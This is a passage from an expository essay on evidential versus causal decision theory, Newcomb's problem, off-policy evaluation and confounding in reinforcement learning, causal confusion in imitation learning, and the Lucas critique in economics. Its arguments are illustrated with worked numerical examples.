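An outside observer may still be right to use a correlation that the agent should ignore. Frank Ramsey held that a person's present choice can be evidence about the past for other people, but not for the person choosing. Price, in *The Practical arrow*, recalls that he and Peter Menzies once based an account of causation on probabilities assessed from the agent's point of view, which may differ from an observer's. A doctor who sees a stranger from the original population light a cigarette should suspect a lesion, but the stranger, who already knew how much they wanted the cigarette, may learn nothing about the lesion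 from lighting it.

### Influences that self-knowledge misses

Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for an agent that is fully rational and knows its own mind. He objected that decision theory should also advise agents that are only partly rational. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may not know how strong their desires are until they act.

Huttegger replies that every decision theory has requirements that real agents fail to meet. Causal decision theory, for example, requires an agent to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He argues that we should therefore compare the best version of each theory. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's point that an agent can have access to its beliefs without being conscious of them or able to put them into words. Comparing the best versions is fair, but it is less helpful for advising or predicting an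 actual agent, whose self-knowledge may well be incomplete.

Bas van Fraassen described a case in which even complete knowledge of one's beliefs and desires isn't enough. Two prisoners who think alike decide separately whether to inform on each other. Suppose each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both inform. If only one informs, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner is better off informing, whatever the other does. Van Fraassen added that a prisoner may slip, deciding on one act but performing the other. Their slips are highly correlated, although neither causes the other.

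Suppose each prisoner fails to act as he decided 10% of the time, and the two always slip together. Both have decided to inform. If one stays silent, both have slipped, and he serves one year. If he informs as planned, so does the other, and he serves five. Evidential decision theory therefore favours silence, because it is evidence of a shorter sentence. This holds even if the prisoner knows his own beliefs and desires, because his slips don't come from them.

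Jeffrey's ratifiability test approves staying silent, even though silence is the worse option whatever the other prisoner does. A prisoner who has decided to inform would expect a shorter sentence if he stayed silent, so informing is not ratifiable. If both have decided to stay silent, a prisoner who does so serves one year. If he slips and informs, the other does too and both serve five, so silence is ratifiable.

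An evidential theorist could evaluate decisions instead of acts. Suppose the prisoner knows that the other has decided to inform. If he decides to inform too, he can expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 years, compared with 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 years if he decides to stay silent. Evaluating decisions gives the right answer here, but a hidden influence could also act earlier, between weighing the options and deciding, and then the same problem would come back.

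Eells and Elliott Sober gave a different defence of the evidential theory. They suggested that an agent with a genuine decision to make should believe that its slips are random with respect to the outcome it cares about. If it thought its act would fit the correlation whatever it decided, it would have no reason to deliberate. Armendt answers that deliberation is pointless only in that extreme case. In the example above, a prisoner still carries out nine decisions in ten, so he has good reason to deliberate. Eells and Sober also argued that decision theory applies less fully as slips become less random, so the evidential theory fails only to the extent that the agent shouldn't be using decision theory anyway. Armendt doubts that decision theory applies in degrees. Even if it does, he says, the evidential theory gives bad advice in problems where decision theory largely applies.

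Slips also weaken the population argument, which assumed that accidental smoking is unrelated to the lesion. Suppose 5% of agents with the lesion smoke by accident, but only 0.5% of the others do. About 71% of the accidental smokers then have the lesion, and about 37% of them get cancer, compared with 14% of abstainers. Agents that rely on these records keep abstaining, so the same correlation persists in the records. An agent can break this cycle only if it recognises that smoking on purpose is different from smoking by accident, but then, like Coco, it has no records of the case it needs.

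Vassend has an objection that applies even to agents that know themselves perfectly. He sees tickles and ratifiability as ways of conditioning on confounders without mentioning causes, and he argues that such conditioning cannot reproduce all causal reasoning. His counterexamples are cases where the best act has no influence on the desired outcome, which he holds evidential decision theory cannot represent.

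Suppose a patient must take one of two pills. One does nothing, and the other lowers the chance of recovery from 60% to 40%. While the patient is undecided and gives each pill a probability of one half, the overall probability of recovery is 50%, so taking the inert pill seems to raise it to 60%. The overall probability is an average over the possible acts, so the best act is always above it unless all acts are equally good. Conditional probabilities therefore make the inert pill look helpful, even though it does nothing and is better only because the other pill is harmful.

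Both theories recommend the inert pill here, so an evidential theorist might say that the theory only has to turn probabilities into choices, wherever the probabilities come from. Vassend replies that the two theories no longer differ if agents may justify their probabilities in any way they like, including by causal reasoning. The tickle defence supports him, because an agent has to know which of its traits lie between the lesion and the act before it can condition on the right ones. Conditioning on a common effect would create a correlation instead of removing one.

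### When the predictor examines the procedure

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. It can take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. In the version used in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011), the predictor is right about 99% of the time. The evidential expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both always yields $1,000 more.

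As in the lesion case, a common cause links the act to something the agent wants. But changing how an agent decides doesn't affect whether it has the lesion, whereas it may affect the prediction of a predictor who examines how the agent decides. If everyone in the lesion population adopts a new procedure, 14% of them still get cancer. If everyone who meets the predictor switches from taking both boxes to taking one before the predictor examines them, their average winnings rise from $11,000 to $990,000. The correlation that supports taking one box still holds when agents follow that advice, provided the predictor reads the new procedure as accurately as the old one.

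The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so leave with a million dollars far more often, and it seems to be up to the agent which group it joins. *Why ain'cha rich?* replies with an analogy. Everyone who flies First Class is rich, and most people who fly Economy are comparatively poor, but nobody should buy a First Class ticket to become rich. The analogy shows that a group's higher average wealth isn't enough reason to join it, since wealth leads people to buy the tickets, but it doesn't show that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A new kind of agent that bought First Class tickets would be no richer for it, but one that took one box might well find the million.

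Weatherson (2024) argues in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that for almost any two decision theories, there are problems in which one of them does better on average. He describes a sequence of choices in which followers of evidential decision theory predictably do worse than followers of causal decision theory.

Those who favour two boxes argue that, once the boxes are closed, someone who could see inside the opaque one would advise the agent to take both, whatever it contained. Lewis admitted that this doesn't persuade the other side, and called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked". Price later proposed a compromise of taking one box in the most extreme, "supernatural" versions of the problem and both in more realistic ones. He suggests that causation itself is strange in the extreme versions, so causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same choice.

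Functional decision theory treats the difference between the two cases as decisive. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, an agent should ask what would follow if its decision procedure produced one act or another. The theory regards the procedure as an abstract object, like a computer program, which can run in more than one place. If the predictor's forecast depends on what this procedure produces, the agent should take one box. Whether the agent has the lesion doesn't depend on the procedure, so the agent may smoke. Causal decision theorists can object that nothing an agent does now affects an earlier forecast. But Isaacs and Levinstein argue that causal theorists can't accuse functional decision theory of managing the news.

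Isaacs and Levinstein do accuse evidential decision theory of it, in a case with no outside predictor. John's captors secretly toss a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. He forgets each round once it ends. John sees a red light, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees one.

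If John doesn't pay, he should assign a 90% chance to the coin having landed tails. If he does pay, he may be in the second round after seeing a green light in the first. One green and one red light cancel out as evidence, so the chance of tails would then be 50%. Since he can't tell which round it is, his estimate if he pays should be between 50% and 90%. According to evidential decision theory, he should therefore pay, even though paying cannot change how the coin landed.

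The reference class reply doesn't help here, because John's evidence is about himself. Isaacs and Levinstein note that requiring ratifiable choices would plausibly change the verdict. The calculation also relies on a disputed view about how someone who doesn't know which round it is should reason.

### Thinking until the correlation disappears

Eells and Jeffrey thought that self-knowledge would lead an evidential agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem too. For this to happen, self-knowledge must remove almost all of the correlation between the agent's choice and the contents of the opaque box. Let M mean that the million is in the opaque box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × P(M | one box), and taking both is worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × P(M | both boxes). Taking both is better only if P(M | one box) exceeds P(M | both boxes) by less than 0.001.

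Brian Skyrms modelled how an agent might get there. In his model, Huttegger explains, the agent grows more and more confident that it will choose whichever option currently looks better. Following Eells and Jeffrey, Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. An undecided agent sees a large gap and leans towards taking one box. As its confidence grows, the gap narrows until it reaches 0.001, where both options look equally good. The agent stops there, almost certain that it will take one box. An agent becomes certain of taking both boxes only if it starts out nearly sure that it will.

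Huttegger instead assumes that the gap shrinks as the agent learns about its own inclinations, even while it is undecided, and does not grow again. A tie between the options no longer ends deliberation, because the agent can still learn more by deliberating. It may lean towards taking one box at first, but once the gap is small enough it starts to favour taking both, and it eventually becomes certain that it will. This happens from almost any starting point and does not depend on the exact equations.

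Huttegger's result is only a partial defence, because it assumes that thinking eventually removes the correlation. He accepts that this can fail, since an agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can learn by reflection, and he doesn't consider that belief irrational. Such an agent lacks what he calls integrity, meaning that it expects something other than its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses to influence what it does. An agent that follows causal decision theory may be in the same position, though it takes both boxes regardless.

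With a million dollars against a thousand, a very small hidden influence is enough to favour taking one box under evidential reasoning. If, given what the agent knows about itself, the million is one percentage point more likely when it takes one box than when it takes both, taking one box has an expected value $9,000 higher. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time gives the agent good reason to suspect that it has missed something about itself.

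### What a predictor's record shows about a new agent

The agent should also ask why the predictor has been right so often. Suppose 99% of past players took one box. A predictor who always put the million in the opaque box would have been right 99% of the time without being able to tell players apart, and a new agent that took both boxes would get $1,001,000. The record is informative only if the predictor was right about most players who took one box and most who took both.

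A predictor's accuracy with people may not carry over to another kind of agent. Suppose the predictor relies on a questionnaire about attitudes to risk and trust. The answers may reveal how people will choose, but a software agent could give the same answers as a typical one-boxer and then take both boxes. The forecast would still follow the answers, so it would no longer correlate with the choice. A predictor that instead runs an exact copy of each player's procedure in the same situation could have the same record with people, but its method should also work on the software, except where the software's choice depends on chance.

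An evidential agent needs very little confidence that the record applies to it in order to prefer one box. Let t be its probability that the predictor is 99% accurate for agents of its kind, and suppose that otherwise the forecast is unrelated to its choice. The gap between P(M | one box) and P(M | both boxes) is then 0.98 × t, because 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The agent prefers one box when this gap exceeds 0.001, which happens when t is just over one in a thousand. A causal agent's choice does not depend on t.

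A forecast of the agent's winnings depends heavily on whether the predictor's method works on the new agent. If it does and the agent takes one box, the agent can expect $990,000. If the method fails and the predictor fills the opaque box for half of such agents regardless of what they will do, the same choice is worth only $500,000. The forecaster can't tell which figure to use from the predictor's record with people, and so has to find out what the predictor examines.

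## Learning to act from the recorded choices of others

A hospital can sometimes work out how well a new treatment rule would perform without trying it on anyone. Suppose half its patients are severely ill, and its doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 60% for severe patients and leaves it at 90% for mild ones. In the raw records, 66% of treated patients and 78% of untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks harmful. The hospital is considering a system that would treat every severe patient and no mild ones.

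A thousand typical records look like this:

| Patients | Number | Recovered | Doctors' probability of this choice | New rule's probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 240 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 30 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 90 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 360 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 |

The weight is the new rule's probability of making the recorded choice, divided by the doctors' probability of making it. Under the doctors' choices, 720 patients (72%) recovered. The weighted number of recoveries is 1.25 × 240 + 1.25 × 360 = 750, so the new rule should raise recovery to 75%.

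For n records, each with circumstances cᵢ, an action dᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, the estimated average outcome under a new rule π* is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ · π*(dᵢ | cᵢ) / π(dᵢ | cᵢ), summed over the records.

Dividing by π cancels the frequencies with which the old agents chose each action, and multiplying by π* replaces them with the new rule's. The result is what the new rule would achieve, provided that P(y | d, c) equals P(y | do(d), c). This holds if the records contain everything that influenced both the old choices and the outcomes.

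In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, researchers use the term "off-policy evaluation" for estimating how well a new decision rule would perform from choices recorded under an old one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that "off-policy" means only that the two rules differ, and that the term does not supply the assumptions that connect them. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally had a simulator in which they could try any action as often as they liked, while economists mostly have records of choices that people made for reasons the records may not contain. A system that learns from other agents' records faces the same limits as the economists.

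The method also requires the overlap mentioned earlier, which means the old agents must sometimes have taken each action the new rule would take, in the same circumstances. Rare actions are almost as bad as missing ones. Suppose the doctors treated 1% of mild patients and the new rule would treat all of them. A thousand records would then include about five treated mild patients, each with a weight of 100, and one more recovery among the five would raise the estimate by ten percentage points.

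Long sequences of decisions make this worse, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the ratios at each step. If doctors make the new rule's choice 80% of the time at each step, only about 11% of records with ten decisions match the rule throughout. Each of those records gets a weight of about 9, and the hospital learns nothing from the rest.

### What the old agents knew and the records omit

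Now suppose the doctors judged severity by looking at the patient and wrote nothing down. The records show only that they treated half of all patients, so the formula can only return the raw figures. It predicts 66% recovery if the hospital treats everybody and 78% if it treats nobody. The true figures are 75% and 60%. A hospital that relied on the formula would stop treating patients, and recovery would fall from 72% to 60%.

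*Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes the same problem in driving records. Drivers brake because the road is icy, but the car's sensors do not record ice. Since ice also causes accidents, we cannot tell from the records whether braking causes them.

Wang and colleagues study two situations in which such records are still useful. In the first, the records include the hidden factor, although the new agent will not see it when it acts, so one can correct for it as for any recorded confounder. In the second, the action affects the outcome only through an intermediate step, and the hidden factor affects that step only through the action. If a drug helps only by lowering fever, and severity affects fever only through the choice of treatment, one can estimate how the drug changes fever and how fever changes recovery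 among patients who had the same treatment, then combine the two estimates to get the drug's effect. They prove that an agent learning by trial and error loses less reward while learning if it starts from records corrected in these ways, and that the loss shrinks towards zero as the corrected records become more informative.

If neither correction is possible, the records still give a range for each policy's recovery rate. The treated patients who recovered make up 33% of all patients. Had the doctors treated the other half too, anywhere from none to all of them might have recovered, so the recovery rate from treating everybody is between 33% and 83%. The same reasoning gives 39% to 89% for treating nobody. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which policy is better. In *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandit*, Zhang and Bareinboim derive bounds on the effects of actions from one agent's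 records and use them in an algorithm for another agent that learns by experiment.

### The greedy casino

Experiments remove the influence of hidden factors, but they can also discard something useful. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, illustrate this with a casino that has two slot machines. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee retell the story in their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, adding that one machine in each pair blinks. Sober gamblers avoid the blinking machine and drunk gamblers are drawn to it, though none of them realise this. Half the gamblers are drunk, and each machine is equally likely to be the one that blinks. The machines can detect whether a gambler is drunk, and the casino has set them to pay out as follows:

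| Gambler | Blinking machine | Gambler's inclination | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 2 | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | 1 | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | 2 | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | 1 | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, which averages 15% on either machine. The law requires a payout of at least 30%. To check this, state inspectors recruit gamblers and assign each one a machine at random. Machine 1 then pays (10 + 50 + 40 + 20)/4 = 30%. Machine 2 also pays 30%, so the casino passes the inspection even though it pays its customers half the legal minimum.

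Someone who wants to win gets no help from either set of figures, because the machines look equally good in both. But gamblers who play the machine they were not inclined to play win 50% of the time when sober and 40% when drunk, or 45% on average. To find this strategy, the gambler has to treat the inclination as evidence. If x is the machine the gambler was about to play, the rule that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose is to choose the action a that maximises

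E[Y_a | X = x],

the expected payout from playing a, among people inclined to play x. An ordinary experiment estimates only E[Y_a], the average over people of every inclination.

With two options, nobody even needs to test the strategy. Half the gamblers are inclined towards each machine, so the inspectors' 30% for machine 1 is an average of two groups. Those who were inclined to play it anyway win 15%, as the records show. If q is the figure for the others, then

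0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q,

which gives q = 0.45. With more than two options this subtraction usually leaves several unknowns. An experimenter can then stop each person just before they act, record what they were about to do, and assign an action at random.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 rounds of 1,000 plays to compare versions of Thompson sampling, a standard method for learning which of several options pays best. They measured each version against an ideal player who could see both the lights and the gambler's sobriety. Ordinary Thompson sampling fell short by an average of 150 wins per round, which is no better than guessing. A version that took the gambler's inclination into account fell short by 11, and one that also started with the records of ordinary gamblers fell short by about 1.

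In a second casino, gamblers who chose for themselves won 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, whereas those assigned a machine at random won 35% and 37.5%. Someone watching the floor would therefore recommend machine 1, while an inspector using random assignment would recommend machine 2. The best strategy was again to switch away from the machine one was inclined to play, since people inclined towards machine 1 won 60% of the time on machine 2, and people inclined towards machine 2 won 30% on machine 1.

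In the tickle defence, an agent's knowledge of its own urge removes a misleading correlation. In the casino, the urge also carries useful information about the lights and the gambler's sobriety that the gambler has not noticed. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best strategy that uses the urge is never worse than the best one that ignores it. If no hidden factor affects both the urge and the payout, the two strategies do equally well.

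A target agent may have no such inclination. Suppose a gambler has a program choose a machine for him, and the payouts still depend on whether he is drunk. If the program picks a machine and then switches, it wins only 30% of the time, because its first pick is unrelated to the lights or the gambler. It can win 45% of the time by asking him which machine he was about to play and picking the other. Even for people, the inclination may not last. A gambler who habitually switches may start to lean towards the machine he intends to end up on, and if he then switches away from it, his win rate falls back to 15%.

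An AI system that replaces human decision-makers can lose information in the same way. In an example from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, a system managing a shop's stock can earn a long-run reward of at most 8.2 if it sees only the stock level, compared with 9 if it also knows whether the manager meant to reorder. They describe a trade-off between autonomy and performance. In their simulations, a system that could consult the human on only 10% of decisions did little better than one that never asked, while one that could do so on 90% did almost as well as one that always asked. In the hospital, a system can use doctors' impressions of patients only if doctors still examine those patients.

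The necessary data can be difficult to collect in medicine because, as Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) argue in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. They suggest recording whether people follow a recommendation, which gives a partial view of what they were inclined to do. Using this information carelessly can lead to harmful recommendations. Suppose healthy, rich patients always take a treatment, less healthy, poor patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it, and it harms everyone slightly. An algorithm that credits good outcomes to whatever treatment a patient took may then learn to recommend the harmful one, because many of the patients who took it were already healthy.

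Della Penna and colleagues therefore combined several ways of assigning credit, including one that ignores whether patients complied. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, their best method saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 more for the best method that ignored compliance.

### Copying experts who saw more

A system can also copy the old agents without estimating effects. In imitation learning, a system learns a task from demonstrations. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a model that predicts the expert's action from the observed circumstances, then uses that model as the target agent's decision rule.

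If the hospital's charts omit severity, a system that clones the doctors treats half of the patients, as they do, but chooses them at random. Only 67.5% of its patients recover, compared with 72% of the doctors', because it lacks their knowledge of severity. Cloning can also improve performance. A program that cloned the casino's gamblers without data on the lights or who was drunk would play each machine half the time and win 30% of the time. That is twice as often as the gamblers win, because the program's choices don't follow the tendencies that the casino exploits.

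In an example from Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, a system learns when to accelerate from drone footage of cars on a motorway. The filmed drivers could see the tail lights of the car in front, which the drones could not. In a simple version, the front car slows down half the time, and a good driver accelerates only when it isn't slowing down. The system that copies the driver also accelerates half the time, but regardless of what the front car does, so it keeps the right distance only half as often as the driver.

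They also state that copying is safe when each action in a sequence meets one of two conditions. Either the inputs the imitator uses for that action block every non-causal path between the action and the outcome, or the action no longer affects the outcome once the imitator's later actions follow. Under the second condition, a later decision can make up for an earlier one that the imitator could not copy properly.

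To test this, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee drew four causal graphs, each with two decisions, and generated 10,000 random models for each graph. They replaced the expert in every model with three imitators. One used the inputs that satisfy the conditions, one used the recorded variables that directly influenced the expert, and one used everything available at the time. The table gives the average gap between the imitator's results and the expert's:

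| Graph | Inputs chosen by the conditions | Expert's own recorded inputs | All available inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 4 | No suitable inputs exist | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Gaps of 0.04% or 0.05% are within sampling error. In graph 1, giving the imitator an extra variable made it worse. In graph 2, the imitator needed a variable that the expert's second decision did not use directly. In graph 3, a good second decision makes up for the first. All the gaps are small, possibly because a hidden factor has little influence in a typical random model. The tail-light example shows that a single case can be far worse than these averages.

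### Taking an effect of an action for its cause

An imitator can fail even when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a system that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

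Suppose the driver brakes once in every hundred video frames, for ten frames, and the light shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterwards, when it is still on, so it is 98% accurate on the recordings. On the road, a system that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the system has braked. Testing it on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the problem, because in all of them the driver decides when to start braking.

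De Haan and colleagues tested how common this is by training networks on demonstrations of five tasks: two simulated control problems and three Atari games. They trained one set on the usual observations and another on observations that also showed the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. With enough demonstrations, the networks that did not see the previous action approached the expert's score. The others needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the networks that saw the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse.

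A driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others, which de Haan and colleagues cite, shows the same pattern without an artificial clue. Two systems learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one of them with access to the car's recent path:

| System | Prediction error on unseen demonstrations | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
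| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The system that predicted better drove worse on all three measures, though the results varied a lot between runs. A car's recent path helps a driver, but it also reveals the driver's recent actions, which people usually continue.

To fix this, De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets to find the one that performed best. On the two control problems, after only tens of trial runs, it performed nearly as well as networks that had never seen the previous action. They also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where the candidate rules disagreed. This helped on the control problems but not in the Atari games, where agreement with the expert predicted the score poorly.

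*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the most common form of the problem, in which imitators that see past observations learn to repeat the expert's last action. The method trains a second network to detect information about that action in the features the imitator uses, and trains the imitator to make that detection fail.

The same confusion occurs when a system learns what people want instead of what they do. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reports a study of three robot tasks in which researchers trained reward models on people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours. Even with large numbers of comparisons, the models relied on features that merely accompanied good behaviour. Demonstrations designed to be instructive reduced the amount of data needed, but every way of collecting preferences was prone to the problem.

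Researchers are still working on causal confusion in robots. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trains a robot to pick up a cube with one arm and pass it to the other. The demonstrator was a script that knew the exact state of the scene, while the robot learned from camera images and its joint positions. During training, six irrelevant cubes stood nearby. Their colours and positions never changed, so the robot couldn't learn from the demonstrations that they didn't matter. When the scene differed from training, a method designed to resolve causal confusion succeeded 82% to 96% of the time, depending on the change.

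## What stays fixed when decision rules change

People who keep deciding in the same way can still make different choices when their circumstances change, so a record of their past choices can mislead a forecaster. Economists predicting behaviour under a new tax system from behaviour under an old one therefore look for quantities that stay the same when the policy changes, and work out the new behaviour from those.

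Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, used a car to illustrate the problem. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how its top speed depends on the accelerator's position. The measurements are good enough for driving at a chosen speed on that road, but they don't show how the car works, and the relation may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction hold whatever happens to the car's other parts. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the degree that it keeps holding when other things in the system change. He took the term from a 1938 memorandum by the economist Ragnar Frisch for a conference on business cycles.

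The same thing happens in a small market where buyers with income m want m − 2p units of a good at price p, and sellers offer p units. The market clears when m − 2p = p, so the quantity sold is always m/3. An economist who plotted sales against income would find a perfect fit. If a crop disease then halves what sellers offer at every price, the market clears when m − 2p = p/2, and sales fall to m/5. The buyers' equation still holds, but the formula m/3 is now wrong because it also depended on the sellers' equation. Haavelmo warned that no analysis of the data can identify the autonomous equations. He called finding them an art that depends on intuition and factual knowledge. Deciding where to put the S nodes in a selection diagram requires the same kind of knowledge.

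Jacob Marschak built on these ideas in 1953. He defined a structure as a set of relations that describe human behaviour, institutions and technology, together with the probabilities of the random disturbances. Rust (2014) points out in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that this definition doesn't require anyone to be rational.

### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large models fitted to past data to advise governments on taxes and inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that these models could not be used to compare policies, however well they fitted. Their equations describe the decision rules of households and firms, such as how much a household spends at a given income. Households and firms choose the rules that are best for the circumstances they expect, including government policy, so a change of policy changes the rules and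 the equations that describe them.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. He assumes that equipment loses 15% of its value a year and that capital costs firms 14% a year. A firm that buys a $100 machine has paid $114 by the end of the year, including the cost of capital, and still owns a machine worth $85, so using the machine for a year costs $29.

Then the government introduces a 10% credit, and a new machine costs $90. If everyone expects the credit to be permanent, used machines lose a tenth of their value too, because buyers can get new ones at a discount. The remaining equipment will be worth $76.50, and the year costs 90 × 1.14 − 76.50 = $26.10. If the credit will be gone next year, the firm can buy at the discount and still own equipment worth $85, so the year costs only $17.60. Firms that expect a credit soon also have a reason to wait, because today's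 full-price machine will lose value when the credit arrives. Lucas's formula for investment gives these figures for three policies:

| Policy | Cost per year without the credit | Cost per year with the credit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, once introduced, is permanent | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Credit lasts one year, then stops for five years on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
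| Credit is on every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In his model, the amount of equipment that firms want rises in proportion to the difference, so the same 10% credit has about 4.5 times as much effect under the second policy as under the first, and about 7 times as much under the third. Lucas added that the ratio of 4.5 would probably be somewhat smaller in a model where firms take longer to adjust. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had published estimates of the effects of such credits, and Lucas considered their work the best of its kind. But they had assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent, whereas governments use these credits to persuade firms to invest now rather than later.

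The firms' goal, the rate at which machines wear out and the demand for the firms' products are the same in all three rows. These are structural parameters, which economists assume stay the same when policy changes. A fitted rule such as "firms buy this many more machines when there is a credit" isn't structural, because it holds only under the policy that produced the data.

The most important application at the time was to inflation. In past data, output was higher when inflation was high, and the big models implied that a government could raise output permanently by accepting more inflation. Lucas assumed that suppliers produce more when prices are higher than they expected, because they partly mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own goods. Suppose output rises by half a percent for each percentage point of unexpected inflation, and everyone expects 2% inflation.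 In a year with 4% inflation, output is then 1% above trend. If the government aims for 4% every year, suppliers come to expect 4%, and output returns to trend.

Lucas proposed estimating people's behaviour as a function of the government's policy rule, θ(λ), where θ describes the behaviour and λ describes the rule, instead of treating θ as a constant. This only works if people know the policy. Lucas thought nobody could forecast the response to a series of unannounced, improvised decisions, because nobody could tell how people would interpret them. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must tell them what the policy is.

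### How much the critique matters in practice

Lucas thought the big models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to get better, and that his argument seldom mattered for them. But he noticed that forecasters rarely used data from before 1947, often refitted their equations, and adjusted the constants whenever recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction. These habits keep a model close to behaviour that changes slowly, but they don't help predict the results of an untried policy.

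Lucas admitted that people's responses to policy account for only part of the drift in fitted equations, since technology changes too. Economists still disagree about how large that part is. Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was attacking, tested whether policy changes had shifted people's behaviour and generally concluded that the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s had other causes. In 1995 Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the literature for evidence that Lucas's critique applied to actual fitted equations and found very little. Jesper Lindé replied in 2001 by simulating an economy in which policy changes did alter people's decision rules. A standard test often failed to detect this in samples as short as the ones economists usually have. The lack of evidence is therefore a weak argument against Lucas, but it doesn't support him either, and his own examples are calculations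 from theory.

It's also unclear how well the alternative, structural modelling, works. Rust wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether structural models had made policy forecasts significantly more accurate. He doubts that any parameter is truly unaffected by policy, and found few clear cases where such a model had measurably improved what a government or firm did. Critics such as Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke prefer experiments, because the conclusions of structural models often depend on assumptions that nobody has checked. Rust agrees that the assumptions are a problem, but thinks economists learn more from experiments when they combine them with a model.

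Several structural forecasts have been accurate, however. The best known concerns BART, a rail system that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1972. Before it opened, Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters who travelled by car or bus. Nobody had yet chosen the train, so the records lacked the overlap needed for reweighting. McFadden's approach was to describe each way of travelling by features such as time and cost, and to estimate how much weight commuters gave to each feature. If V is the resulting score for an option, the probability of choosing option i is

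P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ), summed over the available options j.

Suppose a car scores 0 and a bus −1 for some group of commuters. The formula gives the car 73% of trips and the bus 27%. If a new train's time and cost give it a score of −2, the formula predicts 67% for the car, 24% for the bus and 9% for the train. The structural parameters here are the weights on time and cost, which can be used to score an option that doesn't exist yet.

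In his Nobel lecture, McFadden reported that his team had predicted that BART would carry 6.3% of commuting trips. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. He acknowledged that, given the model's margin of error, some of this accuracy was luck. Kenneth Train, who worked on the project, writes in his textbook on choice models that an early version greatly overestimated how many people would walk to the stations. This was mainly because walking to a BART station was a different experience from walking to a bus stop, so commuters gave a different weight to each minute of it.

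Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin ran a stricter test using PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school. The programme began as an experiment in which some villages received payments and others served as controls. Todd and Wolpin fitted a model of families' decisions about schooling and having children, using only the control group, where no family received a payment. They could still predict the effect of payments because children who go to school give up wages, and wages varied. To a family that weighs only the money, a payment for attending school affects the choice between school and work in the same way as an equal cut in the child's wage. They compared their predictions with what happened in the villages that received payments. Rust calls the forecasts reasonably accurate and gives Wolpin "huge credit" for them, though he expects Angrist and Pischke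 would credit the experiment instead.

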